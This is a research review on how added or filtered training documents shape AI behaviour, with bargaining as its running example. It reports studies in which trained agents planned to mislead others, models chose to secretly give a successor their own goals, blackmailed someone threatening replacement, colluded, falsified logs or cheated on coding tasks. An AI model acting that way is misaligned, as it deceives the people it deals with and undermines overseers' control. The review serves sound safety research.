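The fishery simulation comes closer to negotiation because the agents can talk and make agreements. Five agents share a lake with 100 tons of fish, and each is told to maximise its own long-term income. Every month they privately choose how much to catch, then see what everyone caught and discuss what to do next. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit of 100 tons. If each agent takes 10 tons, 50 remain and the lake refills.

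Some of the trained models answered in the wrong format or drifted into writing articles. To reduce this, the team first gave every Qwen model, including the original, 100 steps of reinforcement learning on tool use. The effects of the documents survived, but the training rewarded only correct tool calls, so nothing in it pushed the models to change how they treated others.

| Group of five Qwen agents | Runs that reached month 12 | Average months survived |
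| --- | --- | --- |
| All original | 5 of 5 | 12.0 |
| Four original, one prosocial | 14 of 15 | 11.7 |
| Four original, one antisocial | 0 of 15 | 3.7 |
| All prosocial | 6 of 15 | 9.3 |
| All antisocial | 0 of 15 | 1.1 |

A single antisocial agent ruined every group. It caught 23.3 tons on average in the first month, while the original agents and the single prosocial agent each caught 10. In all 15 runs, its private notes for that month included a plan to mislead the others. When it promised to keep to a limit, its next planned catch exceeded that limit 82% of the time.

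This was also a poor way for the antisocial agent to maximise its own income. In one run, it caught 49 tons (25, then 24) before the lake was empty, while agents in the all-original groups caught about 113 tons each over the year.

In the same run, the other agents made something like a concession. After taking its 25 tons, the antisocial agent suggested a new limit of 15 tons each, and the others agreed, although the lake would hold only 70 tons the next month, enough to sustain a catch of 7 each. The team picked this one example for its clarity, so it doesn't show how often such concessions happen, but it shows how an agent with no special training can concede to one that starts with an extreme claim.

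In its private notes from that run, the antisocial agent called the pursuit of an unfair edge the "central regularity" of the fishery. The team's instructions for writing the documents had used that phrase about AI use, so the agent had apparently extended a claim about AI users to a group of fishermen. It also adopted exploitation as its own goal. The documents therefore seem to have changed both what the model expected from others and what it tried to do itself.

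Other tests support this. The antisocial copies chose the more Machiavellian answers on a personality test 96% of the time, compared with 22% for the original model. On a set of open-ended questions that often expose harmful attitudes, their alignment rating was 23 out of 100, down from the original's 84. A developer who used documents like these to make a model negotiate more cautiously could also make it dishonest.

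The all-prosocial groups also did worse than the all-original ones. Both kinds of training made the agents negotiate less. Persuasion, disagreement and attempts to reach consensus made up 79% of turns in the all-original groups, 36% in the all-prosocial groups and 11% in the all-antisocial groups. In one antisocial group, the discussion of fishing ended with two agents analysing the hidden motive behind a request to summarise some findings. Some of the failures may therefore come from damage to the model's ability to hold a conversation, which would be a serious problem in bargaining.

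### How many documents it took

To test whether a smaller amount of antisocial documents would still have an effect, Kumar and colleagues mixed them into ordinary web text and kept the total amount of training fixed. When the documents made up 1% of the tokens, the models endorsed the claim about exploitative users 64.4% of the time, compared with 13.3% after training on web text alone. That 1% came from only about 130 different documents, each used about three times in training.

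The amount of money sent didn't follow the dose in the same way. Models trained on 1% antisocial documents sent a stranger $4.38 on average, and those trained on 100% sent $3.51, a small difference for a hundredfold increase in dose. An experimenter who measured only the models' stated beliefs would learn little about how much their behaviour changed.

The 1% figure also applies to a short training run on a finished model, where it amounts to roughly 140,000 tokens. In the 500-billion-token pretraining run that Tice and colleagues used, 1% would be 5 billion tokens. The experiment doesn't show whether a 1% share would work equally well in pretraining, or whether a much smaller share would be enough.

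### Tone, misaligned AI and other explanations

The antisocial documents were gloomy as well as critical of people, so their tone might explain the results. To check this, the team wrote emotional stories about good and bad luck in which nobody was to blame. In one pair, an orchard produces a huge crop after a warm spring in the happy story and loses all its blossom to frost in the sad one. The team trained one copy of Qwen on the happy stories and another on the sad ones. Neither copy adopted the antisocial view of AI users.

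But tone did affect how much the model sent. In the version of the trust game used for this comparison, the original model sent $3.5. The copy trained on sad stories sent $2.5, even though it expected about as much back as the original did. The copy trained on happy stories sent $3.4, so extra training on documents doesn't always raise transfers. The prosocial and antisocial copies both sent more than the original, $5.5 and $4.1, perhaps because their documents had something in common, such as the subject of AI use. There was only one training run for each set of stories, so the smaller differences could be chance. Neither of the copies trained on stories gave usable results in the fishery, where the one trained on sad stories often answered with a long, sad story and no number.

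Another possibility is that the model was imitating the AI assistants in the documents, which help people exploit others. In the first of two tests of this, the team trained copies of Qwen on documents about misaligned AI, borrowed from Tice and colleagues. These copies endorsed the claim about exploitative users only 7.8% of the time. When one of them joined four original agents in the fishery, 5 of 15 groups reached month 12. None of that copy's 102 private decisions included a plan to mislead, compared with 38 of 56 for the antisocial agent. But these copies expected only $7.52 back from a stranger, less than the antisocial copies did, and groups made up entirely of them exhausted the lake in less than two months on average. Text about misaligned AI therefore also changed social behaviour, but in a different way.

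The team then regenerated the antisocial documents with instructions to leave out descriptions of how assistants behave, though some remained. Copies trained on this version endorsed the claim about users 100% of the time, and a single copy was still enough to ruin every fishery group. But they sent $2.09 instead of $0.08 to a person with an exploitative record, and in the dictator game they gave a person $9.39 of their $10 instead of $3.02. Two sets of documents can therefore produce the same stated belief about people but very different behaviour towards them.

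Kumar and colleagues also intervened on the models' internal activations to test whether a general change in character or mood explained the gap between the prosocial and antisocial copies' transfers. When they limited how far the models could drift from the usual assistant character, the gap grew from $1.77 to $2.26. Moderate changes along a direction associated with negative emotions moved transfers by at most $0.13. These results make both explanations less likely but don't rule them out.

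### What changed with OLMo

In OLMo, unlike in Qwen, the two kinds of training moved transfers to strangers in opposite directions. The original model sent a stranger $2.3, the prosocial copies sent $3.4 and the antisocial copies sent $1.1.

The antisocial copies sent less than a third as much as the prosocial copies, even though they expected slightly more in return. They expected $13.2 back from sending $10, while the prosocial copies expected $12.6.

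With an exploitative record, antisocial OLMo also sent more to a random device ($3.5) than to a person ($1.5). But prosocial OLMo sent the device even more, $6.5, whereas with Qwen the antisocial copies had trusted the device most.

The fishery results were similar for mixed groups. No group with one antisocial OLMo agent reached month 12, while 7 of 15 groups with one prosocial agent did. But all 15 entirely prosocial groups collapsed, and even the original OLMo avoided collapse in only 3 of 5 runs.

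In both models, prosocial copies sent more to strangers than antisocial copies, and a single antisocial agent ruined every group. The effects on expected returns and the comparisons with the original model were much less consistent.

### From trust to bargaining

A model's belief about the other party could change what it demands. Suppose again that A and B can divide 100, and A gets 20 if there is no deal. A can make only one demand. B will certainly accept a demand of 50, and will accept 60 with probability *p*. If A demands 60, it gets 60*p* + 20(1 − *p*) on average, or 20 + 40*p*, which is more than 50 only if *p* is above 0.75. A model that puts the chance of acceptance at 70% should therefore demand 50, and one that puts it at 80% should demand 60, so documents that moved the belief by only ten points could change the split.

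People seem to adjust their offers in this way. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026), participants expected ChatGPT to be more self-serving than a human player and offered it less money when they knew it was making the decisions.

But a poor opinion of the other party doesn't always justify a lower offer. A purely self-interested responder should accept almost any offer, while a stubborn one might refuse every unequal split. The antisocial documents described people as exploitative but didn't specify which kind of responder they would be. Documents meant to change a model's demands would probably have to describe how people respond to particular offers.

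Suspicion could also make a model less flexible. The antisocial copies of Qwen saw bad intentions behind 78% of harmless requests, versus at most 2% for the other models. For requests that could serve either good or bad purposes, they did so almost every time, regardless of the user's earlier requests. A negotiator this suspicious would struggle to recognise when the other party was following a different but reasonable rule of fairness.

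None of these games involved haggling. In the trust and dictator games, the model made one transfer that the other player could not refuse. The fishery agents could argue about limits, but each chose its own catch and nobody could block it. The experiment therefore did not measure the lowest offer a model would accept or how quickly it would concede.

A smaller comparison raises doubts about relying on beliefs at all. Kumar and colleagues asked five frontier models why people use AI assistants. All five put legitimate self-advancement first, yet they made very different decisions in the games.

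The team also compared OLMo at different stages of training. A pretrained version with some extra conversational training rated task completion as the main motive of AI users, while the finished assistant rated self-advancement highest. Post-training by itself may therefore change a model's assumptions about people, including any that a developer added through documents earlier in training.

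## Adding and filtering documents while a model is pretrained

Kumar and colleagues trained assistants that had already been post-trained, so they couldn't test whether the effects of documents survive post-training. Tice and colleagues could, because they pretrained models from scratch, changed only the text about AI systems, and gave every model the same post-training. They measured whether a model would choose to deceive or disobey its developers, which is very different from how it would divide money. But their experiment directly compares two ways of changing the pretraining documents, adding synthetic ones and filtering existing ones.

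### Four models with different text about AI

The main comparison is between four of the 6.9-billion-parameter models described earlier. One was trained on ordinary data. For another, the team used its blocklist to remove most text about AI from both pretraining and midtraining. The other two were trained on ordinary data plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total and showed AI systems behaving well for one model and badly for the other. The team released the documents, and OpenAI has since tried them on its own models.

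The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the goals the developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The misaligned option usually has some practical appeal, such as more autonomy. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions based on essays, blog posts and podcasts about AI risk, and the other 1,503 based on a textbook on AI safety.

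The team generated synthetic documents only for the situations in the article questions, so the textbook questions test whether the effect extends to situations the documents didn't cover. Small models often favour an answer because of its position, so the team presented the options in both orders. They also averaged over several wordings.

These are the rates at which the base models chose the misaligned action:

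| Training data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Aligned documents added | 9% | 6% |
| Misaligned documents added | 51% | 40% |

Adding aligned documents worked much better than removing text about AI, and the effect carried over to the textbook questions. The misaligned documents had a small effect on the questions they covered and none on the others. Perhaps the web already contains so many stories about dangerous AI that another 1% adds little. If so, a developer might more easily change a bargaining default by adding descriptions that are rare on the web than by adding common ones.

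### Early documents, late documents and post-training

The team also tried adding the documents later. In one variant, they added about 500 million synthetic tokens during midtraining and none before. In another, they midtrained the model on ordinary data, then continued pretraining it on a billion tokens, half from synthetic documents and half repeated from the midtraining data.

All the models then went through the same fine-tuning and the same training on pairs of answers. The fine-tuning data included ordinary safety examples but nothing aimed at the situations in the test. The table gives the rates on the article questions before and after post-training. The post-trained models had no system prompt beyond instructions on how to answer.

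| When the model saw the documents | Aligned: base model | Aligned: after post-training | Misaligned: base model | Misaligned: after post-training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 45% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Throughout | 9% | 13% | 51% | 27% |
| Midtraining only | 6% | 24% | 67% | 45% |
| Continued pretraining only | 1% | 15% | 74% | 46% |

Documents added late changed the base models most, but post-training undid more of their effect. Before post-training, the ordinary model's odds of choosing the misaligned action were about 8 times those of the model with aligned documents throughout, and afterwards they were about 3.5 times as high. Relative to the model given the documents in continued pretraining, the ordinary model's odds fell from about 90 times as high to about 3 times.

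Under the formula for reinforcement learning given earlier, post-training would multiply both models' odds by the same factor, leaving these ratios unchanged. The team's post-training was mostly supervised fine-tuning, which the formula doesn't cover, and the ratios shrank a lot. In bargaining, for example, if a base model proposed the 60/40 Nash solution 20% of the time (odds of 1 to 4), documents that multiplied those odds by 8 would raise the rate to 67%. If post-training cut the factor to 3.5 and changed nothing else, the rate would be 47%. Documents about bargaining could have a much smaller effect.

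Prompting lowered the rate much less than the documents did. When the team told the ordinary post-trained model that it was a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, its rate fell only from 35% to 34%. The same prompt lowered the rate of the model with aligned documents throughout from 13% to 9%. Other kinds of training can also produce a low rate. OLMo 3 7B, a public model of similar size with different pretraining and fuller post-training, scored 15% without the prompt.

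Surprisingly, the model with misaligned documents throughout ended up better than the ordinary one, at 27% against 35%. Its rate had already dropped sharply early in midtraining, although 1% of its data was still about misaligned AI. Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation. Early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to discourage in post-training, as some studies of toxic text suggest. But the models that saw the misaligned documents late ended up worse than the ordinary one, so exposure alone can't be the reason. Each model was also trained only once, and chance differences between runs could be large. A developer who added documents about greedy negotiators to make a model greedier couldn't be sure of the direction or size of the effect.

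Tice and colleagues conclude that developers can get most of the benefit by adding documents late, which is much more practical because it works on an existing base model. But their comparison varies the amount of synthetic data as well as the timing. The model given documents throughout was trained on about eleven times as many synthetic tokens as the other two. The two models given documents late were trained on the same number of synthetic tokens, but these made up 1% of the midtraining data and half of the continued pretraining data, which may be why continued pretraining held up better.

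### A test of timing with the same documents

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it matters when in pretraining a model is trained on added text, keeping the amount of that text fixed. The researchers inserted comments into about 10% of their pretraining documents. Half of the annotated text was all the text that a classifier had rated harmful, and the other half was a random sample of harmless text. The comments averaged 53 tokens and judged the preceding passage by a written list of principles, in the first person, as the future assistant might. One model with 3 billion parameters was trained on the comments throughout pretraining, and another was trained on the same comments only at the end. Both models were then fine-tuned in the same way.

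The early comments affected values much more than the late ones did. On moral dilemmas unlike anything in the comments, the model trained on the comments early chose the risky action 19 percentage points less often than the model trained on them late. Neither adding the comments late nor filtering out the harmful documents improved on ordinary pretraining on these dilemmas. In a smaller pair of models, trained on a fifth as much text, the gap between early and late was about 4 points. Late comments protected against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, at least as well as early ones.

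These results are compatible with those of Tice and colleagues if late documents can teach a model what to do in familiar situations but are worse at changing how it handles unfamiliar ones. Tice and colleagues used documents written for the situations in their test, while the dilemmas were new to both of Minder's models. A developer who wants a model to consider outside options when it buys office supplies could reasonably start with continued pretraining. If the model should also consider them when it divides computing time or negotiates a ceasefire, the developer might have to add the documents much earlier.

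Most of the improvement on the dilemmas disappeared when the fine-tuning examples were ordinary answers rather than ones with the same voice and principles as the comments. And when Minder and colleagues rewrote the comments in the third person for a smaller model, that model followed the principles barely better than one trained without comments. Tice and colleagues got large effects from third-person descriptions and ordinary fine-tuning, so a first-person voice isn't always necessary. Still, someone testing documents about bargaining should include a version in which the assistant comments on the negotiation.

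### What later training changed

Companies often train a finished assistant further on their own tasks. To imitate this, Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their post-trained models on 1.86 million conversations containing multiple-choice questions and Python problems. The models then made misaligned choices at about the same rates as before this fine-tuning.

An early draft reported that, in a smaller test, the ordinary model seemed to lose the benefits of post-training while the model with aligned documents seemed to keep them. After the larger test failed to show this, the team withdrew the claim and wrote that they had been "mostly reading tea leaves". The final results show that the effect of aligned documents lasts through unrelated training, but not that the documents make post-training more durable.

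The aligned documents, however, gave no consistent protection against harmful fine-tuning. The team trained the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations for dangerous sports. This kind of narrow training can make a model misaligned in general, and it did so in all four models.

When Minder and colleagues fine-tuned their models on harmless chemistry lessons, all the models did worse on the tests of values, though those with early comments still scored higher than the others. Mixing in some of the earlier safety examples, equal to 5% of the number of chemistry examples, recovered most of the loss.

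None of this later training was about bargaining. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own sales records would give it thousands of examples of offers and concessions, which could conflict directly with the documents. Even a small share of conflicting examples may be enough to override what the documents taught. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) overrode a motive taught through documents by changing 2% of the fine-tuning examples.

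### Side effects on ability and personality

Tice and colleagues tested the post-trained models on seven standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. The ordinary model averaged 49%, the model with aligned documents throughout averaged 45%, and the two with documents added late averaged 47%. Filtering alone lowered the average by about one percentage point.

Some scores dropped by more than the averages suggest. With aligned documents throughout, scores fell from 85% to 74% on easy science questions and from 66% to 55% on physical common sense. Another model, which combined aligned documents with filtering, had normal scores on both, but its arithmetic score fell from 35% to 24%. Because the team trained each model only once, it is hard to tell whether these drops reflect real damage or chance.

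These tests could also miss damage that matters in a negotiation. Some of the models Kumar and colleagues trained lost track of the conversation in the fishery game, and a multiple-choice test wouldn't reveal that. A developer would need to check whether the model can still follow several rounds of offers.

The effects on personality were narrow. The models barely differed on a questionnaire about five broad traits, including agreeableness. The base model trained with aligned documents scored lower on Machiavellianism and psychopathy than the ordinary base model, but post-training removed most such differences. So documents about AI systems that refuse to deceive their developers probably won't make a model concede more easily, which is reassuring for a developer who adds them for safety. But a developer who wants softer bargaining can't rely on general text about good AI and would have to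 write about bargaining.

### How close the test was to the training documents

Tice and colleagues generated many documents for each article question, with an average of 123 aligned ones in the first version of the dataset. A model could therefore choose the aligned answer because it had seen almost the same situation, without having acquired a general tendency. The textbook questions make this explanation less likely, since the team generated no documents for them and the rate of misaligned answers still fell from 40% to 6%. But the same model wrote both sets of questions in the same format, and AI safety textbooks and essays cover many of the same dilemmas.

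In the online discussion of the early draft, one researcher guessed that much of the effect came from how closely the documents resembled the test, citing two sets of fiction that had worked much less well. One was a set of classic novels rewritten to include a kind and steadfast AI companion. The other was a set of stories about a virtuous character, identified only by an invented token, who followed a list of principles.

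The team replied that the stories contained too little relevant information. Most of the text was plot and scenery, with perhaps a twentieth as much direct description of how the character should behave. They concede in their paper that closeness to the test may still be the main reason for the difference. The comparison can't separate the two explanations because the stories differed from the successful documents in both subject and density of relevant information.

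Both explanations lead to similar advice for writing about bargaining. A novel in which two merchants happen to haggle is probably a poor use of training tokens. A short case study that gives both sides' outside options, the opening demands and the final split contains much more of what the model should learn.

The two explanations differ in how widely the documents would change the model's bargaining. If closeness matters most, documents about house sales might change how the model bargains over houses and little else. An experimenter could check this by writing pretraining documents about house sales and salaries, then testing how the model bargains over water rights or shared computing time. Testing it on house sales with different names and prices would be a much weaker test.

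### What filtering takes away

Filtering had a modest effect on the base model and a smaller one after post-training, when the filtered model chose the misaligned action 31% of the time, compared with 35% for the ordinary model. Filtering also added little to the effect of including aligned documents. The base model's rate was 4% with both filtering and aligned documents, compared with 9% with the documents alone. After post-training, the combination was slightly worse than the documents alone, at 16% compared with 13%.

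The filter's crudeness may be part of the problem. It removed any document with certain terms, such as "OpenAI" or "HAL 9000", and any that combined a word like "robot" with a negative word like "dangerous". For example, it removed a news report on a public meeting about the ethics of military AI.

Filtering works much better against specific knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of the same size on filtered data to keep them from learning biology that could help someone build a weapon. They flagged suspicious documents with a keyword list, and in one version they then used a small classifier to select which of the flagged midtraining documents to remove. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. When the models judged answers without seeing a list of options, they did no better than chance on the dangerous material.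 Filtering did not visibly reduce their general abilities.

The ignorance was also hard to reverse, and withstood up to 300 million tokens of further training on the kind of text the filter had removed. But when O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant passage in the prompt, the filtered models could still use it to answer correctly.

Anthropic got a smaller effect with a similar approach. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the model's advantage over chance fell by about a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Its scores on harmless tests didn't fall significantly.

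Filtering can also be more precise than removing whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove a model's medical knowledge while keeping its knowledge of biology. They trained a classifier to mark individual tokens as medical, then either hid those tokens from the model or left them visible without training the model to predict them. For the same loss of medical ability, this reduced ability in biology less than document filtering did.

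The effect grew with model size. When the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was trained with the medical tokens hidden, a model trained on unfiltered data could predict medical text equally well with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30.

Filtering has been less successful against tendencies such as producing toxic text or complying with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because such tendencies don't depend on precise facts found in a few documents. Rathi and Radford argue that a filter can keep a model from seeing most medical terms, but toxic text is largely made of ordinary words that the model will see elsewhere.

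A bargaining default looks more like a tendency. A model doesn't need a rare fact to demand 80% instead of 50%, and it will see examples of high demands in novels, court reports and sports news even if a filter removes every negotiation manual. Negotiating skill is more like medical knowledge, because it depends on things a model has to learn from somewhere, such as the effects of anchoring or how to work out another party's outside option from its offers. On this evidence, filtering negotiation text would reduce a model's skill more reliably than it would reduce how much the model demands.

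### Should developers filter negotiation text?

A chapter on hard bargaining might tell sellers to open high and invent a rival offer, present these tactics as normal, and explain how buyers can spot an invented offer. A developer may want to remove only the suggestion that lying is normal, but a filter that deletes the chapter also deletes the advice on spotting lies.

That advice matters more under some bargaining rules than others. In the earlier example, the Nash solution gives A 60 of the 100 because A can get 20 without a deal. Now suppose B falsely claims to have another offer worth 50. If A believes this, it maximises (*a* − 20) × (50 − *a*), which peaks at *a* = 35, so A gets 25 less than before. If A instead always proposes an equal split, it still asks for 50, because it ignores outside options.

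Adding documents that teach the Nash solution makes it more important for the model to tell whether claims about outside options are true. If the developer also filters out text about bluffing, the model could follow a fairer rule but get worse deals.

Rathi and Radford's filtered models could distinguish medical from non-medical text almost as well as an unfiltered model, but they were much worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A model with little exposure to hard bargaining might similarly recognise that B is applying pressure but fail to tell a real deadline from an invented one. This is only an analogy, since the words used in bargaining are far more common than medical terms.

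Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions. The model that had never seen medical tokens learned this better than the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. Recognising the subject can be enough for this task, but a negotiating agent has to judge each claim and decide how much to concede, so it can't refuse whenever the other side bargains hard.

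Filtering also wouldn't stop an owner from making the agent bargain aggressively. The owner could paste a guide to hard tactics into the prompt, and the agent could probably use it, just as the filtered biology models used the passages they were given. A developer could likewise restore some of what the filter removed by giving the agent a short guide to common tricks, but the agent would then need the right guide for each negotiation.

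A commenter on Tice and colleagues' draft argued that filtering out discussion of AI would remove most of the information about whether an AI system's action is good or bad. If later training rewards a bad action, a model without that context may draw the wrong lesson from it. The team replied that they didn't expect to recommend such filtering. The same problem could arise in bargaining if reinforcement learning rewards a model for a profitable lie about a rival offer. A model that has read why such lies are wrong might at least treat the lie as an exception.

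The case for filtering is strongest for narrow material, such as detailed instructions for forging a competing bid. These instructions resemble hazardous biology more than a general attitude because they contain precise knowledge that appears in few documents. Removing them would barely hinder an honest negotiator.

Filtering might also affect norms. Chen and colleagues suggest that removing documents that encourage deception or sabotage might make models less inclined to deceive or sabotage. The drop from 45% to 31% in Tice and colleagues' base models fits this, although only a 4-point difference remained after post-training.

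Token-level filtering might let a developer filter out norms while keeping the rest of a document. Suppose a passage reads, "Sellers often claim to have a rival offer when they don't. You should do the same." A developer could train the model to predict only the first sentence. Nobody seems to have tried this with bargaining, and it would be harder than filtering medical terms because the classifier would have to distinguish describing a tactic from recommending it.

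The developer would also have to check the classifier on real documents. In Chen and colleagues' study, the classifier that did best on machine-written examples failed when used as a second check on real pretraining data. Filtering with it slightly increased the model's score on hazardous knowledge instead of lowering it.

It is probably better to leave most negotiation text in and add documents that show a different response to it. In many of Tice and colleagues' aligned documents, the AI system considered the misaligned action, including why it might be useful, and then chose the aligned one. In a bargaining version, B could claim to have another offer worth 50, and A could ask to see it. When B has nothing to show, A could consider inventing an offer of its own, decide against it, and propose 60/40.

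## Trials by OpenAI and Google on their own models

The models Tice and colleagues trained were small and had fairly light post-training. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since tried similar documents on their own models, which are much more capable. OpenAI found little effect except on questions that closely resembled the documents. Google DeepMind had many failures before it got broader improvements, which came mainly after it added example conversations. Both companies were trying to make a model more honest and better behaved, and neither measured bargaining. Google DeepMind's failures are useful to anyone writing negotiation documents, because its model picked up unintended habits from some of the training text.

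### OpenAI's three versions

In March 2026, Tomek Korbak and colleagues reported the first trial in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*. They made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model from 2025. They trained one on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) in which AI systems behave well, and another on the same number of documents in which AI systems behave badly. The third did not go through this stage.

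OpenAI used documents from the midtraining set that Tice and colleagues had released, without mixing in ordinary text. The documents include news articles, lecture transcripts, textbook chapters and film plots. In one film plot, an AI that monitors another AI's code chooses honesty over deception. In a news feature from the misaligned set, a similar monitor finds a security flaw and doesn't report it.

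All three versions then went through the same reasoning post-training, with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning problems. The team left out safety training because it could have strengthened or hidden the effect of the documents. The versions scored about equally well on difficult science questions and programming contests, so the documents did not obviously harm the model's abilities.

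### Results by distance from the documents

OpenAI tested the models on tasks that were progressively less like the documents, and had them reason before each answer or action.

| Type of test | Aligned compared with misaligned documents | Compared with no documents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiple-choice questions | Aligned clearly better | Model without documents in between |
| Chat | Similar on five of seven tests, each better on one | Both the same or better |
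| Agentic tasks | No consistent difference | No significant difference on average |

The multiple-choice questions were the same ones Tice and colleagues had used. The three versions ranked in the expected order. Compared with the original study, the gaps between them were smaller, and all three chose the aligned action much more often. The gaps were even smaller on the textbook questions, which are a little less closely related to the documents.

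The chat tests were more varied. One checked whether the model followed the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models. Another had the model continue real ChatGPT conversations that the team selected because they tended to produce deception. The version trained on aligned documents behaved better on a test of whether the model would blackmail someone who threatened to replace it, but the version trained on misaligned documents behaved better on a set of difficult trade-offs in areas such as health and law.

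In the agentic tasks, the model could secretly break rules or cheat on coding problems that had no honest solution. The version trained on aligned documents did best on two tests, one of collusion with another agent and one of falsifying logs, but worst on a test of checking a long document. In both chat and agentic tasks, further reinforcement learning affected behaviour more than the choice of documents did.

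For bargaining, the closest equivalent of the multiple-choice test would be a question about which of two splits an AI should propose. Negotiating a supply contract by email as an agent would be much less like what the documents describe. OpenAI's evidence suggests that a clear change in a model's answers to the question would be a poor guide to how it negotiates the contract.

### When misaligned documents helped

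Documents about badly behaved AI sometimes improved behaviour, as they did in one of Tice and colleagues' models. OpenAI has no good explanation either, but suggests that both sets of documents made alignment failures more salient to the model, which then learned good behaviour more efficiently from reinforcement learning. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) provide some related evidence that descriptions of bad behaviour can be useful in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*. They reduced later misalignment in a 120-billion-parameter model with documents that confined bad behaviour to a specially labelled context, although the method didn't work reliably in a smaller model or a larger one.

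Some of the improvement over the version without documents could also have come simply from extra training. That version was trained on 340 million fewer tokens, and OpenAI didn't train a version on unrelated documents. Kumar and colleagues faced a similar problem when both their prosocial and antisocial documents made Qwen send more money to strangers.

An experimenter testing documents about fair negotiators would also need a model trained on documents about greedy negotiators, one trained on unrelated documents, and one given no extra documents. Comparing these models would separate the effect of the documents' content from the effect of any text about bargaining, or of extra training in general.

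OpenAI presents its results as preliminary and lists several variations it didn't try:

- The documents could include demonstrations of good behaviour, explanations of the Model Spec, or reasoning about whether an action complies with it.
- The developer could use more than 340 million tokens.
- The documents could come earlier, during pretraining, where their effects might last better.
- The tests could check whether the documents make a model better at recognising that someone is testing it.

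The last of these would matter for bargaining too. A model that recognises the ultimatum game as a test might offer half, then drive a much harder bargain over a real purchase.

### Google's documents and example conversations

In June 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team described its trial in *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, by McDougall, Conmy and Nanda. The team adapted a method called model spec midtraining to train a list of positive traits into Gemini 3 Flash.

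The team first wrote Reddit threads, blog posts, emails and research papers about a world in which Gemini has these traits. It midtrained the model on these documents, then fine-tuned it on conversations in which the assistant shows the traits without mentioning them.

The larger Gemini 3.1 Pro generated the conversations one trait at a time. It wrote a situation in which the trait should affect the answer, then answered with the trait described in its system prompt. A separate copy revised the answer to fit the trait better without sounding forced. Before training, the team removed poor or repetitive examples. It also deleted the system prompt so that Gemini 3 Flash would learn to show the trait without an instruction.

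Most of these conversations were single requests for advice about a difficult situation, and the four tests were deliberately different. In one, the model played a therapist, and another model playing a client with delusions tried over many turns to get it to agree with those delusions. Two others gave the model tools and a reason to break rules, such as pressure to perform well or a threat to its autonomy. In the fourth, an auditing model had five turns to make Gemini act against a particular trait, and could change its approach after each reply.

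The example conversations improved results on all four tests, by amounts the team describes as mild to significant. The documents improved results on most of the tests, often adding to the effect of the conversations. General chat quality and coding ability stayed about the same. The team also tried training on pairs of better and worse answers instead of single good ones, but the gains were small and inconsistent, and training was less stable.

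The multi-turn tests are the most relevant to bargaining. The team points out that some failures are almost invisible in a single exchange, such as a model changing its position whenever the user pushes back. Conceding too easily in a negotiation is the same kind of failure.

### Failed attempts and lost abilities

The team spent many weeks of staff time on midtraining that produced no positive results and often severely damaged the model's abilities before it found a version that worked. It had begun with a version of Gemini that had already been trained to chat, and midtraining seemed to undo some of that training. Starting from the pretrained model instead appeared to help. The team also changed many other things without testing each one separately, so its explanations are informed guesses.

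Training on the example conversations, which contained no tool calls, also sometimes made the model worse at using tools. This was easy to mistake for good behaviour, because in a test where the model should refuse to do something harmful with a tool, a model that could no longer use the tool properly might give a made-up reason for not doing it. Mixing the example conversations with the ordinary fine-tuning data helped considerably.

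A negotiating agent's results could mislead an experimenter in the same way. If the agent had to submit offers through a tool but had lost the ability to use it, it would leave the other side's demands unanswered and might appear to be holding firm. Before interpreting a lower agreement rate as toughness, the experimenter should check that the agent can submit and accept an offer when told exactly what to do.

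Google's early midtrained models could also state the traits before they reliably showed them in conversation. The team asked abstract questions, such as what three important values are, and scored how well the answers matched the list of traits. Midtraining raised these scores much more than example conversations did. Asking a model about fair division would therefore be an easy way to check whether it has learned the content of bargaining documents, but it wouldn't show whether the model bargains differently.

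### How a trait spreads to every situation

Google tried early on to teach the model to ask for clarification when a request was ambiguous. Each example was reasonable, but in all of them the right response was to ask. The model learned to always ask, even when the question was "What is 1+1?"

The team's explanation is that if too much of the data has the form "if X, then do Y", the model can predict it just as well by learning "always do Y", because X is true in every example. The data therefore doesn't show the model what to do when X is false.

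A small calculation shows how other examples would help. Suppose every document describes a negotiation in which the AI should compromise and does. A model that always expects a compromise predicts all of them correctly. Now suppose that in 20% of the documents, the AI has good reason to refuse and does so. If the model ignores the circumstances, its best guess is an 80% chance of compromise every time. Training penalises a prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually happened, so the average penalty per document is

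−0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ 0.50.

A model that has learned when to refuse can reduce this almost to zero, so learning the condition now improves its predictions. With refusals in only 2% of the documents, the possible reduction is about 0.10. This treats each document as a single prediction, which is a big simplification, but it suggests that a few refusals among many compromises would do little to teach the model when to refuse.

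A model can also overgeneralize from a very small part of its training data. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published its fine-tuning data. About 250 of the roughly 940,000 examples corrected questions with false premises about inventions, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" The trained model also rejected true premises, denying that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. The problem became less common when Murray and colleagues trained models with fewer of these corrections or added examples that accepted true premises about inventions.

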